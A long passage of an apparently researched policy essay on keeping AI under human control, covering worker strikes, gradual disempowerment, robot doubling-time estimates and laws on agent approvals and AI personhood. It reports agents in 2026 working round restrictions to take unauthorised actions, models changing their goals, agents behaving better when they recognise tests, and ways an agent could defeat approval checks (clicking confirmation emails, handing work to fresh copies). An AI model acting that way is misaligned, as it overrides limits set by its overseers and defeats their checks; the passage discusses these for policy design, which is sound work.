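Workers outside the factories have leverage too. In June 2026 a strike by South Korea's ready-mix concrete transport union disrupted construction at major chip sites (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Such a strike slows the growth of AI but does not stop systems already running. A strike in the chip factories would also take years to shut down existing data centres, if their chips last as long as recent experience suggests. Power workers could shut down many data centres within days,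 but they might also black out homes and hospitals, and the public might well turn against them before the strike achieved anything. As hospitals, banks and food suppliers came to rely on AI, even a strike that hit only data centres would do similar harm.

A broader movement might use votes and protests as well as strikes. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over lost jobs to win a lasting international ban on advanced AI research. They think unions and small businesses would respond more readily to a threat to their livelihoods than to warnings about extinction. They also think labour movements could organise across borders better than a small group of AI safety experts.

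Sterri and Skjelbred's plan depends on automation arriving suddenly. If it came slowly, some people would find new work and governments could calm the rest with small concessions. Workers who lost their jobs one at a time might blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects. They call this "ethically dubious", though less so than letting AI accidents happen to frighten people. They also warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, raise international tensions and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

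If they are right, limits that slow the loss of jobs would also weaken the pressure for a stronger ban. Sterri and Skjelbred add that a ban on using AI would have little popular support and would let research continue, so very powerful systems would arrive all at once when the ban ended. This is a serious objection to staffing rules on their own, but a much weaker one to a package that also limits automated research. Politicians also do not seem to need an unemployment crisis before they propose bans on superintelligent AI, though proposing a ban is much easier than passing one.

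AI might also become dangerous before it causes mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers must keep selling useful products to attract the enormous investment they need, so widespread automation would probably come before dangerous AI. But a company could earn a great deal from programmers and scientists while most other people kept their jobs, and it might never sell its most capable system.

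Sterri argues in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that ordinary people won democracy and welfare states partly because organised workers could stop production. Full employment and elites' fear of revolution also helped. As AI replaces workers, they lose the power to stop production just when they need new institutions to support them. People might have to use that power while most of them still have jobs and see little reason to strike.

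### Gradual disempowerment

The same loss of leverage is central to the argument that AI could gradually disempower people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need people to function. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this encouraged states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or join a coup.

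AI could remove each of these needs without anybody planning it. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that does not, and a government that automates its army may gain an advantage over its rivals. As companies profit from automation, they can spend more on lobbying for laws that allow more of it. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would make workers easier to replace.

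Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue. These states need less tax from their citizens, so they can give them less attention. Redistributing the profits from AI would keep people fed, but it might make the problem worse, because the government would hold the money that citizens depend on.

Keeping human workers would slow some of these changes much more than others. Wages and income taxes give the public influence only if a large part of the public earns wages. A law that kept 100,000 technicians essential to the AI supply chain would do little for everyone else's income. Oil states also need their oil workers, but most of their citizens have no part in producing the oil. A small group of essential workers can still have a large effect when it acts on behalf of the wider public, as Iranian oil workers did when their strikes helped bring down the Shah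 in 1979. But the public would depend on the technicians being willing to do the same.

The case for limits is stronger for armies and police forces. A government that needs thousands of human soldiers and officers must keep their loyalty, which it could lose by ordering them to suppress a public that includes their families and neighbours. Limits on robots could preserve this check if they covered military and police robots. Rules requiring human approval could also keep officials and judges involved in decisions about citizens, although an official who signs whatever the machine recommends provides little protection.

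These limits would do little about AI's influence over culture. People might still get their news, entertainment, friendship and political opinions from AI systems. The limits also would not remove competition between states. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries restrict AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. They expect restrictions on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more wealth a restriction costs, the stronger the reasons to evade it.

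Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would drift so far without resistance. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that worsens disempowerment and leaving out the political movements and conflicts that would probably counter it. He expects some of the largest disruptions to come from people reacting to advanced AI before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or go unnoticed. But people also need some means of winning these conflicts, and automation takes away one such means, their labour.

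### When dependence protects people

AI's dependence on people is most likely to protect human control when the people it needs are numerous, spread across many countries and employers, and have skills that neither AI systems nor other workers could quickly learn. They must be able to find out what their work supports, using sources the AI does not control. They also need a safe way to talk to each other, the legal right to stop work, and enough public support to survive the consequences of stopping. Human soldiers and police must be free to refuse to force them back to work.

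Two power plants with 500 workers each would count equally towards a legal quota for human staff, even if only the first gave people any control over AI. Suppose engineers at the first plant understand the equipment and can cut power to a data centre without blacking out the nearby town. Independent inspectors tell them what the data centre is doing, and colleagues at other plants have agreed to support them if they act. At the second plant, an AI system tells each worker through an earpiece which valve to turn, and anyone who refuses loses the job to somebody from a waiting list.

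Even the first plant would protect people only for a limited time. Its owner would still have reasons to automate it, and an AI system could wait for that to happen. The delay would be valuable if people used it to make AI systems safer, or to build institutions that would still answer to them once their labour was no longer needed.

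## How soon could robots replace those people, and how fast could they multiply?

Human crews would stop being essential once companies had built enough robots that could do their work. In late 2026 robots fall well short in both skill and number. But their skills have improved sharply since September, and factories now make several times as many humanoids as they did a year ago.

### Robots in late 2026

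Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000 from two research firms. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 from a third firm, IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts shipments from China alone at more than 40,000. The total for the whole year will probably be between 40,000 and 100,000. On IDC's figures, shipments doubled about every five months over the past year, though from a very small base.

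It is less clear how much work these robots do. According to the Chinese industry report, the sector has moved from small trials to routine use. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes robots working on trial factory lines, which is closer to what Western companies have shown.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced the results of one such trial, at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers for the production line. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics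 2.5* (2026) points out. If the 96% refers to single brackets and a robot handles 100 an hour, somebody has to correct four mistakes an hour. One person could probably do that for several robots, so the factory would still need some workers, but fewer.

General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra made no mistakes at adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts, they got a total of five dishes into a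 dishwasher, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracks the odds that the best system of the day will outscore a fixed system from 2024. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that these odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Yet the top language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots. Each success takes about half an hour and $115 of computing, while a worker paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for that time. If the recent pace continued for a year, the top model would complete nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter. Three months of data are a weak basis for choosing between these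 forecasts, especially since two models released eight days apart account for most of the recent jump.

Hands are still a weakness. In July, a robot with a five-fingered hand running DeepMind's previous model screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Simple two-fingered grippers did much better, inserting parts precisely in about 90% of attempts. The newer model used at Mercedes closes a toolbox lid 93% of the time but sweeps rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Industrial work may not need human-like hands, though. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid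 fingers and no sense of touch.

Batteries seem a smaller obstacle. Most humanoids run for only a few hours on a charge, but some can swap their own batteries, and a factory can plug in any robot that stays in one place. Repair is a more serious obstacle, because a robot that spends its working life replacing broken robots doesn't increase the total.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is very fast physical growth that begins once robots and factories can build more of both without human labour. Today a company that wants to expand can order more machines, but it cannot manufacture workers. If robots did all the work, one factory could produce both the machines and the workers for the next one.

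Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. The process would begin after AI had automated most research and office work, because digital tasks leave far more data for AI systems to learn from. It would also be slower, because a company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies almost at once, whereas a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build a million robots. The speed matters for human control because many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster growth would allow a takeover sooner.

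In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, as in the arrangement Cotra and Lee discussed, and AI systems could coordinate whole factories. Forethought estimates AI guidance could double output per worker, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Better management might triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three gives a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to about ten.

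That figure is probably too high. Top firms are ahead partly because they have better workers, so the first two gains overlap. Output also depends on machines, so a chip factory that doubled its staff would make hardly any more chips. But even a threefold gain would be enormous, and it wouldn't require any robots.

The second stage begins when robots take over the physical work as well. Factories would make parts for one another's machines until, together, they could reproduce every machine in the network, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoids, because most equipment suits the human body. Later factories could use robots of whatever shape worked best.

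Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs fell in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year. The next three would take half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on. The total time in years is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which never exceeds six, however many doublings there are. Real growth would have to slow as energy, materials and space ran short. The cost data also come from industries that took decades to improve. If some of that improvement depended on time as well as the number of units produced, robots would get cheaper more slowly than this calculation implies.

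In the third stage, very small machines build things from tiny parts. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so Forethought suggests that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks. This stage is the most speculative, and an industrial explosion could transform the world without reaching it.

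### Two estimates of the doubling time

The second stage depends on how long the first doublings take. Forethought estimates this in two ways. Both estimates assume that AI is cheap and plentiful and can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, but that the machines are no better than today's.

The first method compares what factories are worth with what they produce. If their physical capital is worth *K* and they add value *V* each year, they need *K*/*V* years to produce as much as they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add about $2.6 trillion of value:

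*T* = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought's text gives these sums in billions, though they must be in trillions, and its summary table inverts both this fraction and the next one. The results are still correct.

Forethought lengthens the estimate because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour. It also shortens the estimate because factories without people could run day and night, and good AI management might make them two to four times as productive. Its adjusted estimate is about one year or less.

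Strictly speaking, *K*/*V* is a payback time. If every new machine started work as soon as it was finished, growth would compound continuously and the doubling time would be *T* × ln 2, or about 17 months instead of 25, before any other adjustment. But the figure also leaves out the mines, power plants and railways that manufacturers depend on, which would have to grow too.

The second method asks how quickly a humanoid could earn enough to pay for another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three, because a robot could work day and night, and by two, because skilled AI control would make it more productive than the average worker. The robot would then earn $240,000 a year and cost about $100,000 to make:

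*T* = 100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Five months is too short, mainly because of the cost of factories. Today's robot price includes only a small part of that cost, since the owner can spread it over perhaps ten years of production. A factory that had to pay for itself in one year would add ten times as much to the price of each robot. Building a factory in a few weeks, if possible at all, would also cost far more than building it in the usual one or two years. These problems are much smaller at a doubling time of about two years, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves that estimate, assuming AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up much of the robot's cost. That brings the second estimate close to one year as well.

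Forethought acknowledges that the second method is weaker. If a robot worked two shifts a day at half a person's speed, it would earn $40,000 a year and take two and a half years to pay for itself. Wages would also fall as millions of robots competed for the same jobs, and robot parts would become more expensive.

Wear could matter just as much. If a robot can produce the equivalent of itself in *T* years and lasts *L* years, the population grows at a rate of roughly 1/*T* − 1/*L* a year. With *T* at one year, robots that lasted five years would multiply at 80% of the rate of robots that never wore out, and robots that lasted two years would multiply at 50% of it. Robots that lasted one year would not increase in number. Cheap repairs would raise these growth rates, but so far few humanoids have worked in factories long enough to show how long they last.

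### A whole economy without workers

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, accounts for the missing mines and power plants with input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. One entry might record the electricity and ore that go into aluminium, and another the aluminium that goes into aircraft. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder uses all these tables to calculate the fastest rate at which every industry could expand together while each produces enough for the others' daily needs and new factories.

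The American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, give a doubling time of roughly one year, or well under two years with construction delays included. An economy that gave half its output to people instead of reinvesting it would double every 20 months, and one that stopped using fossil fuels would take closer to two years. Metals and minerals would not stop this growth, because mining is only about 1% of output.

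Binder's method also shows why a robot's short payback time can be a poor guide to how fast the economy could grow. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy would still take about a year to double, because it would need new power plants and factories as well as robots.

The starting phase would be slower. Binder imagines that AGI arrives today, when there are few automated factories and the machine tools to build them are scarce. Total production would then take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production could rise much faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, because humanoids use parts similar to those in cars and existing industry could switch to making humanoids.

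The three estimates of about a year all depend on the assumption that AI can already do all the work, including the work of people whose skills nobody has written down, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Forethought also gives a wider range than its headline figure, since the appendix with the detailed calculation ends on "a few years". If the shared assumption holds, a doubling time between one and three years seems a reasonable reading of this evidence.

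### Why growth might be slower

Robots have multiplied more slowly in the past. According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but people did the work and the underlying industries already existed. Adoption also depends on owners finding a machine reliable and worth buying. Lee's delivery robots, for example, worked well but spread slowly.

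Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay the explosion by a few years, and that it would still happen if there were a few tasks robots could not do. If people had to keep doing one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. This is a good answer if the remaining task is carrying boxes, but a much weaker one if it is adjusting a machine that only a few thousand people understand, because former cashiers and lorry drivers could not learn to do that in a year.

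Chip factories are the most important example. They need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML ships several dozen a year, and customers often order more than a year ahead. Before ASML could make more, the specialist suppliers of its mirrors and lasers would have to expand. The factory itself takes two to four years to build, partly because concrete needs time to harden and some equipment faults appear only after weeks of testing.

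Engineers must then get the new factory to make chips that work. A wafer goes through a thousand or more steps over about three months, and a small change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Engineers run wafers, look for the cause of the defects, change the process and run more wafers. If they needed eight rounds, one after another, the work would take two years even if the analysis between rounds took no time. AI could reduce the number of rounds by testing many changes at once, and could skip steps that did not matter to a particular test. Better simulation would also help. But some defects appear only in large-scale production, so finding them would still require making real chips and waiting for the results.

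Replacing repair crews with robots would make a chip factory less dependent on people but not much faster. If the world's capacity to make advanced chips grew by 14% a year, roughly the rate the industry was projecting in 2025, it would double every 5.3 years. Even if AI made that growth 30% faster, doubling would take more than four years.

Binder finds that robots and chips are such a small part of an automated economy's output that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow its growth. But even at high prices, chipmakers cannot buy more lithography machines than have been built. AI uses only about one in eight advanced logic chips, though, so existing factories could in theory increase its supply about eightfold by switching production from phones and laptops, if the industry also expanded memory and packaging to match. Chip-making might therefore hold back an industrial explosion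 after its first few doublings rather than at the start.

### The arithmetic of delay

The doubling time matters far more than the number of robots at the start. If *N*₀ robots double every *D* years, the time they take to reach *N* is:

*t* = *D* × log₂(*N* / *N*₀)

Suppose 20,000 robots can do useful work in factories and their number doubles every year. After nine years there would be 20,000 × 2⁹, or 10.24 million. The table shows how long it would take to reach ten million from different starting points.

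| Robots at the start | Time to double | Years to reach ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 year | 9.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 year | 12.3 |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 2 years | 24.6 |

If the robot population doubles every year, starting with a tenth as many robots adds only about 3.3 years, the time it takes to grow tenfold. Halving the growth rate adds nine years. A government that scrapped 90% of existing robots but let factories build new ones at the old rate would therefore gain little time, despite the great effort involved.

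The same formula helps explain why Cotra and Lee disagree. Growing from 20,000 to 200 million robots takes about 13 doublings. Lee allows ten to twenty years for mass production, which implies one doubling every 9 to 18 months, close to Forethought's estimate. Most of the gap between Lee's forecast and Cotra's must therefore come from when they expect robots to become good enough to replace people, and how many robots they think AI would need.

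Real growth would be less smooth. If Binder is right about how quickly existing industry could switch to making robots, converted car factories with human workers might build the first few million, and the nine years could shrink to four or five. Shortages of chips or skilled technicians could lengthen that time again.

Steady doubling would also give little warning. In the nine-year example, half of the ten million robots would appear in the final year. Three years before the end there would be only about 1.3 million, and a minister could conclude that machines were still far from replacing the workforce. If the government waited to act until robots reached a tenth of the number needed, it would have 3.3 years left. If a law then took two years to pass and enforce, a little over one year would remain.

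## Can a law limit how much AI does without human approval?

Robots may take years to spread, but AI agents already write software, send messages and spend money for their owners. A law could require agents to get a person's approval before some of these actions. It would be most likely to work if banks and cloud companies also had to enforce it, and if the list of actions were short. People who had to approve everything an agent did would soon approve it without looking.

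### What the law must define

Suppose a law bars AI agents from paying anyone more than $1,000 without human approval. An agent could avoid the limit by making twenty payments of $900, so the limit would have to cover the total over some period. The agent could also send its request to another AI system, so the law would have to require a person's approval. That person would need enough time and information to judge the request, and the authority to refuse it. If nobody answered, the payment would have to wait, because an agent that could go ahead after an hour without a reply could make unapproved payments overnight, when nobody was there to review them.

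A law also has to specify how much a single approval covers. Somebody who tells an agent to organise a conference may have agreed to the general plan, to a budget or to each of 300 bookings. Approving the plan takes the least effort, but the agent will probably change it if the first hotel is full.

It is also unclear which software should count as an agent. A law that closely described today's agents would soon be out of date, and one that covered all "autonomous" software might include spam filters. Lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by regulating the action instead, for example by requiring banks to get a person's confirmation for a payment, whatever software requested it. But companies already use ordinary programs to pay wages and regular bills, so the law would need an exemption for fixed instructions a person had set up in advance.

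### Where full autonomy begins

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels of autonomy by how much the AI model decides. The refund example in the table is only an illustration.

| Level | What the AI model decides | Example: a customer wants a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The model writes a reply and the program displays it |
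| Router | Which prepared path to follow | It sends the request to refunds, not repairs |
| Tool call | Which prepared function to run, and with what details | It runs the refund function with an amount and an account number |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | It checks the order, emails the warehouse and pays the refund |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes a program that connects to the bank in a way nobody had prepared |

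Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, drew on marketing material, industry surveys, case studies and research. They listed 14 values, from accuracy to privacy, and judged how giving AI agents more control would affect each one. They expect more autonomous agents to be more helpful and, if they are accurate, to save more time, but they also expect mistakes to build up over many steps. Security would change most at the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code and could create security holes that no developer had foreseen. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders.

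"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and recommends that developers stop at semi-autonomous systems. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

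Supporters of full autonomy answer that it could help scientists understand human intelligence and could make up for human mistakes. Some think that AGI could bring large economic gains and help with climate change and hunger, and that AGI would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over AGI too.

The claim about benefits now looks outdated. Agents that write and run their own code produce much of the world's new software, which is plainly useful. The paper does limit its definition to code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent working on a sealed-off computer. But then the five levels are a poor guide to danger. A coding agent with no internet connection can do little harm outside its own computer, while a multi-step agent with one ready-made function for moving money could empty a company's account. A law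 would have to cover what an agent can access as well as how it works.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) set a different threshold in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. On their scale, systems at the lowest level pursue objectives set by people, those at the next level can also adapt to their surroundings, and those at the highest level can develop their own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it reaches the highest level without responsible human oversight. They argue first that an AI system could replace its assigned goal with one that threatened humanity's existence, and they cite tests in which leading models modified their goals. They also argue that models learn deception and prejudice from human data and may not show it until after release. They say the rule against full autonomy should have no expiry date, because some of these dangers would not fade with time.

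This definition is closer to what people fear about AI, but a court would struggle to apply it. An agent told to increase sales might decide to open a bank account. Lawyers could argue about whether that was a new objective or a step towards the old one, and nobody can yet reliably tell by examining the model's internals. An inspector could more easily test whether a person can stop the system and whether it can take certain actions without approval.

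### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that autonomy is most dangerous when a system is also general and highly intelligent. An autonomous system carries out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight. A general one can do many kinds of work, including work nobody trained it for, and an intelligent one matches human experts. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, works at expert level but is also narrow. A system with all three properties could replace people altogether, and Aguirre thinks nobody could control one that far exceeded human ability.

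Aguirre wants to close the "gates" to such systems, but the detailed proposal would not ban all of them. A system strong in two of the properties would need independent safety audits before release. The developer of a system strong in all three would need government approval before training, and would then have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed below an authorised level and build in a kill switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre would ban outright only systems that exceeded a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power used to train or run them.

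Because new regulators take time to set up, Aguirre would start with liability. Anyone who built or ran a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. To count as passive, the system would have to be nearly incapable of acting alone even after modest modification. That condition matters because a programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent with fairly little extra software.

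The threat of having to pay damages would do little to deter a company that thought a catastrophe very unlikely, and no court could collect damages after an AI takeover. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and that regulators must do so instead.

The proposal would also be more disruptive now than when Aguirre published it in March 2025. Aguirre described GPT-4 then as general but neither strongly autonomous nor expert-level. Today's best agents can do a day of expert work on their own in many fields, so they would probably need the strictest form of approval. The proposal might now take existing products off the market instead of delaying future ones, as it would have then.

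Aguirre asks for more than a general assurance of safety. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the guarantee for an autonomous system is a number, such as the probability that it will exceed its permitted scope, together with a reason to believe that number. Testing can supply such numbers, but only slowly. If an agent breaks its limits with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million tasks without a single breach:

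*n* ≈ 3 / *p* = 3,000,000

Even at one breach per million tasks, agents that carried out 100 million tasks a day would break their limits about 100 times a day. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and an agent that recognised a test might behave better during it.

Aguirre therefore hopes for mathematical proofs that, for example, a person can always shut a system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and AI may help them do the same for much larger ones. They might start with the software that surrounds a model and connects it to the outside world.

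### Approvals and permissions

California adopted a simple approval rule in September 2026. Its new laws prohibit employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, and bar lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The laws are meant to protect workers and clients, not to prevent an AI takeover. A rule against relying "solely" on AI is weak for either purpose, because an employer might argue that it had complied if a manager glanced at the recommendation and signed it.

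A list meant to preserve human control would cover actions that could help an AI system gain resources or escape, especially those that are hard to reverse. Besides large payments and orders for computing power, it might include copying a model to new machines, ordering materials from a biology laboratory and giving any agent new permissions. It might also include training a new model, though keeping AI from developing AI raises further problems.

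Confirmation would have to come through something the agent could not operate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent with access to a user's screen can act much as the user could, without setting off any warnings. If a bank emailed a confirmation link, an agent that managed the user's email could click it. A physical key the user had to touch would be harder to bypass, although the agent might still persuade the user to touch it.

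A government could also limit how long an agent runs. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* describes chips that run a model only for a licensed amount of time or computation, then stop it unless somebody renews the licence. Renewing a licence takes much less human attention than approving each action. But an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day, so somebody who renewed its licence daily would learn little about what it was doing. Its owner might also automate the renewals, or pass unfinished work to a fresh copy of the agent. To prevent the latter, the limit would have to cover the whole task, including work done by other copies.

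Limits on an AI agent's permissions work even when no one is monitoring it. For example, an agent without a password for the payroll system cannot change anyone's salary unless it finds a security flaw. The main difficulty is that owners will want to give the agent more passwords so that it can do more work.

Incidents in 2026 showed why the agent itself cannot be trusted to enforce any of these limits. In tests and in ordinary use, some agents took unauthorised actions on real websites, often by working round a restriction when they could have stopped. They did little damage, but an agent that treats a blocked action as a problem to solve may also ignore an instruction to ask for permission, or switch off a filter if it can. The bank or cloud company on the other side of the transaction is better placed to refuse.

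### Duties to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on a general duty of oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

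These rules require a person to approve each decision only in remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system recognises a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. European or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Systems already in use by then will mostly be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities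 must comply by 2 August 2030.

Even then, Article 14 will do little about the dangers that most concern Aguirre. It is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in particular uses, so a general-purpose agent that wrote software or traded shares could easily fall outside it. Its requirements would still be useful in a stricter law, because nobody can meaningfully approve an action they do not understand or cannot reverse.

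### Keeping AI from owning property or running companies

Several American states have passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and sue. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, plants or the weather. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person", according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Its sponsors had cited companies that appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs* (2026).

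Other states have considered similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but in June a law on AI in schools was among the state's only AI regulations, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A Kentucky bill would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by barring AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, and from owning or controlling property. It was still in a House committee in spring 2026.

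Ohio's additions matter because an AI system does not need to be a legal person to control wealth. A company is already a legal person, and its human director could sign whatever the AI system recommended. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might even allow a firm with no human members, run by software under its founding agreement. Cryptocurrency is even harder to regulate, because anyone or anything that holds the secret key can spend the money, regardless of who legally owns it.

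These laws would therefore do little to stop an AI system already hiding its actions. They could do more against gradual disempowerment. If AI systems could own property, courts and police would have to protect their wealth from people who wanted it back. If the law barred them from owning property, a government that discovered an AI-run business could seize its assets or hand them to a human owner. A stronger rule might require every company to name a person who could overrule its AI systems and would be held responsible for what those systems did.

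Tony Rost objects in The Regulatory Review that the personhood laws are permanent, although nobody knows what future AI systems will be like. Some of the bills also declare that AI is not conscious. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests that the bans should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding should trigger a review. A review is better for human control than automatic expiry, because a ban might expire just when AI companies had the most influence over legislators. Lawmakers could also leave consciousness out of the laws, as Utah did, because an AI system with a large fortune might be just as dangerous if it were conscious.

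### How many requests can one person check?

Companies now run agents in large teams, and each agent can work for many hours. If an agent ran day and night, took one action every ten seconds and needed approval for one action in a hundred, it would make about 86 requests a day. A supervisor who spent five minutes on each could check 96 in an eight-hour shift, so one agent would take up almost the whole shift.

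| Agents | Requests a day | Time for each, with one supervisor | Supervisors needed at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 5.6 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 864 | 33 seconds | 9 |
| 100 | 8,640 | 3.3 seconds | 90 |
| 1,000 | 86,400 | 0.3 seconds | 900 |

For one person to supervise 100 agents properly, the law could require approval for at most about one action in 9,000. Even a very short list of actions that need approval might require a large workforce. If 100 million agents, a number within Li and Bye's estimate for the next two years, each made one request a day, checking the requests would take about a million people working full time.

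The speed and length of these tasks will change, but the supervisor will have no more hours in the day to review them. Agents could group related requests, and another AI system could reject the obviously bad ones first. The supervisor would then have fewer and harder cases to review, but would have to trust the second system not to miss anything or cooperate with the agents.

### Do people check what they approve?

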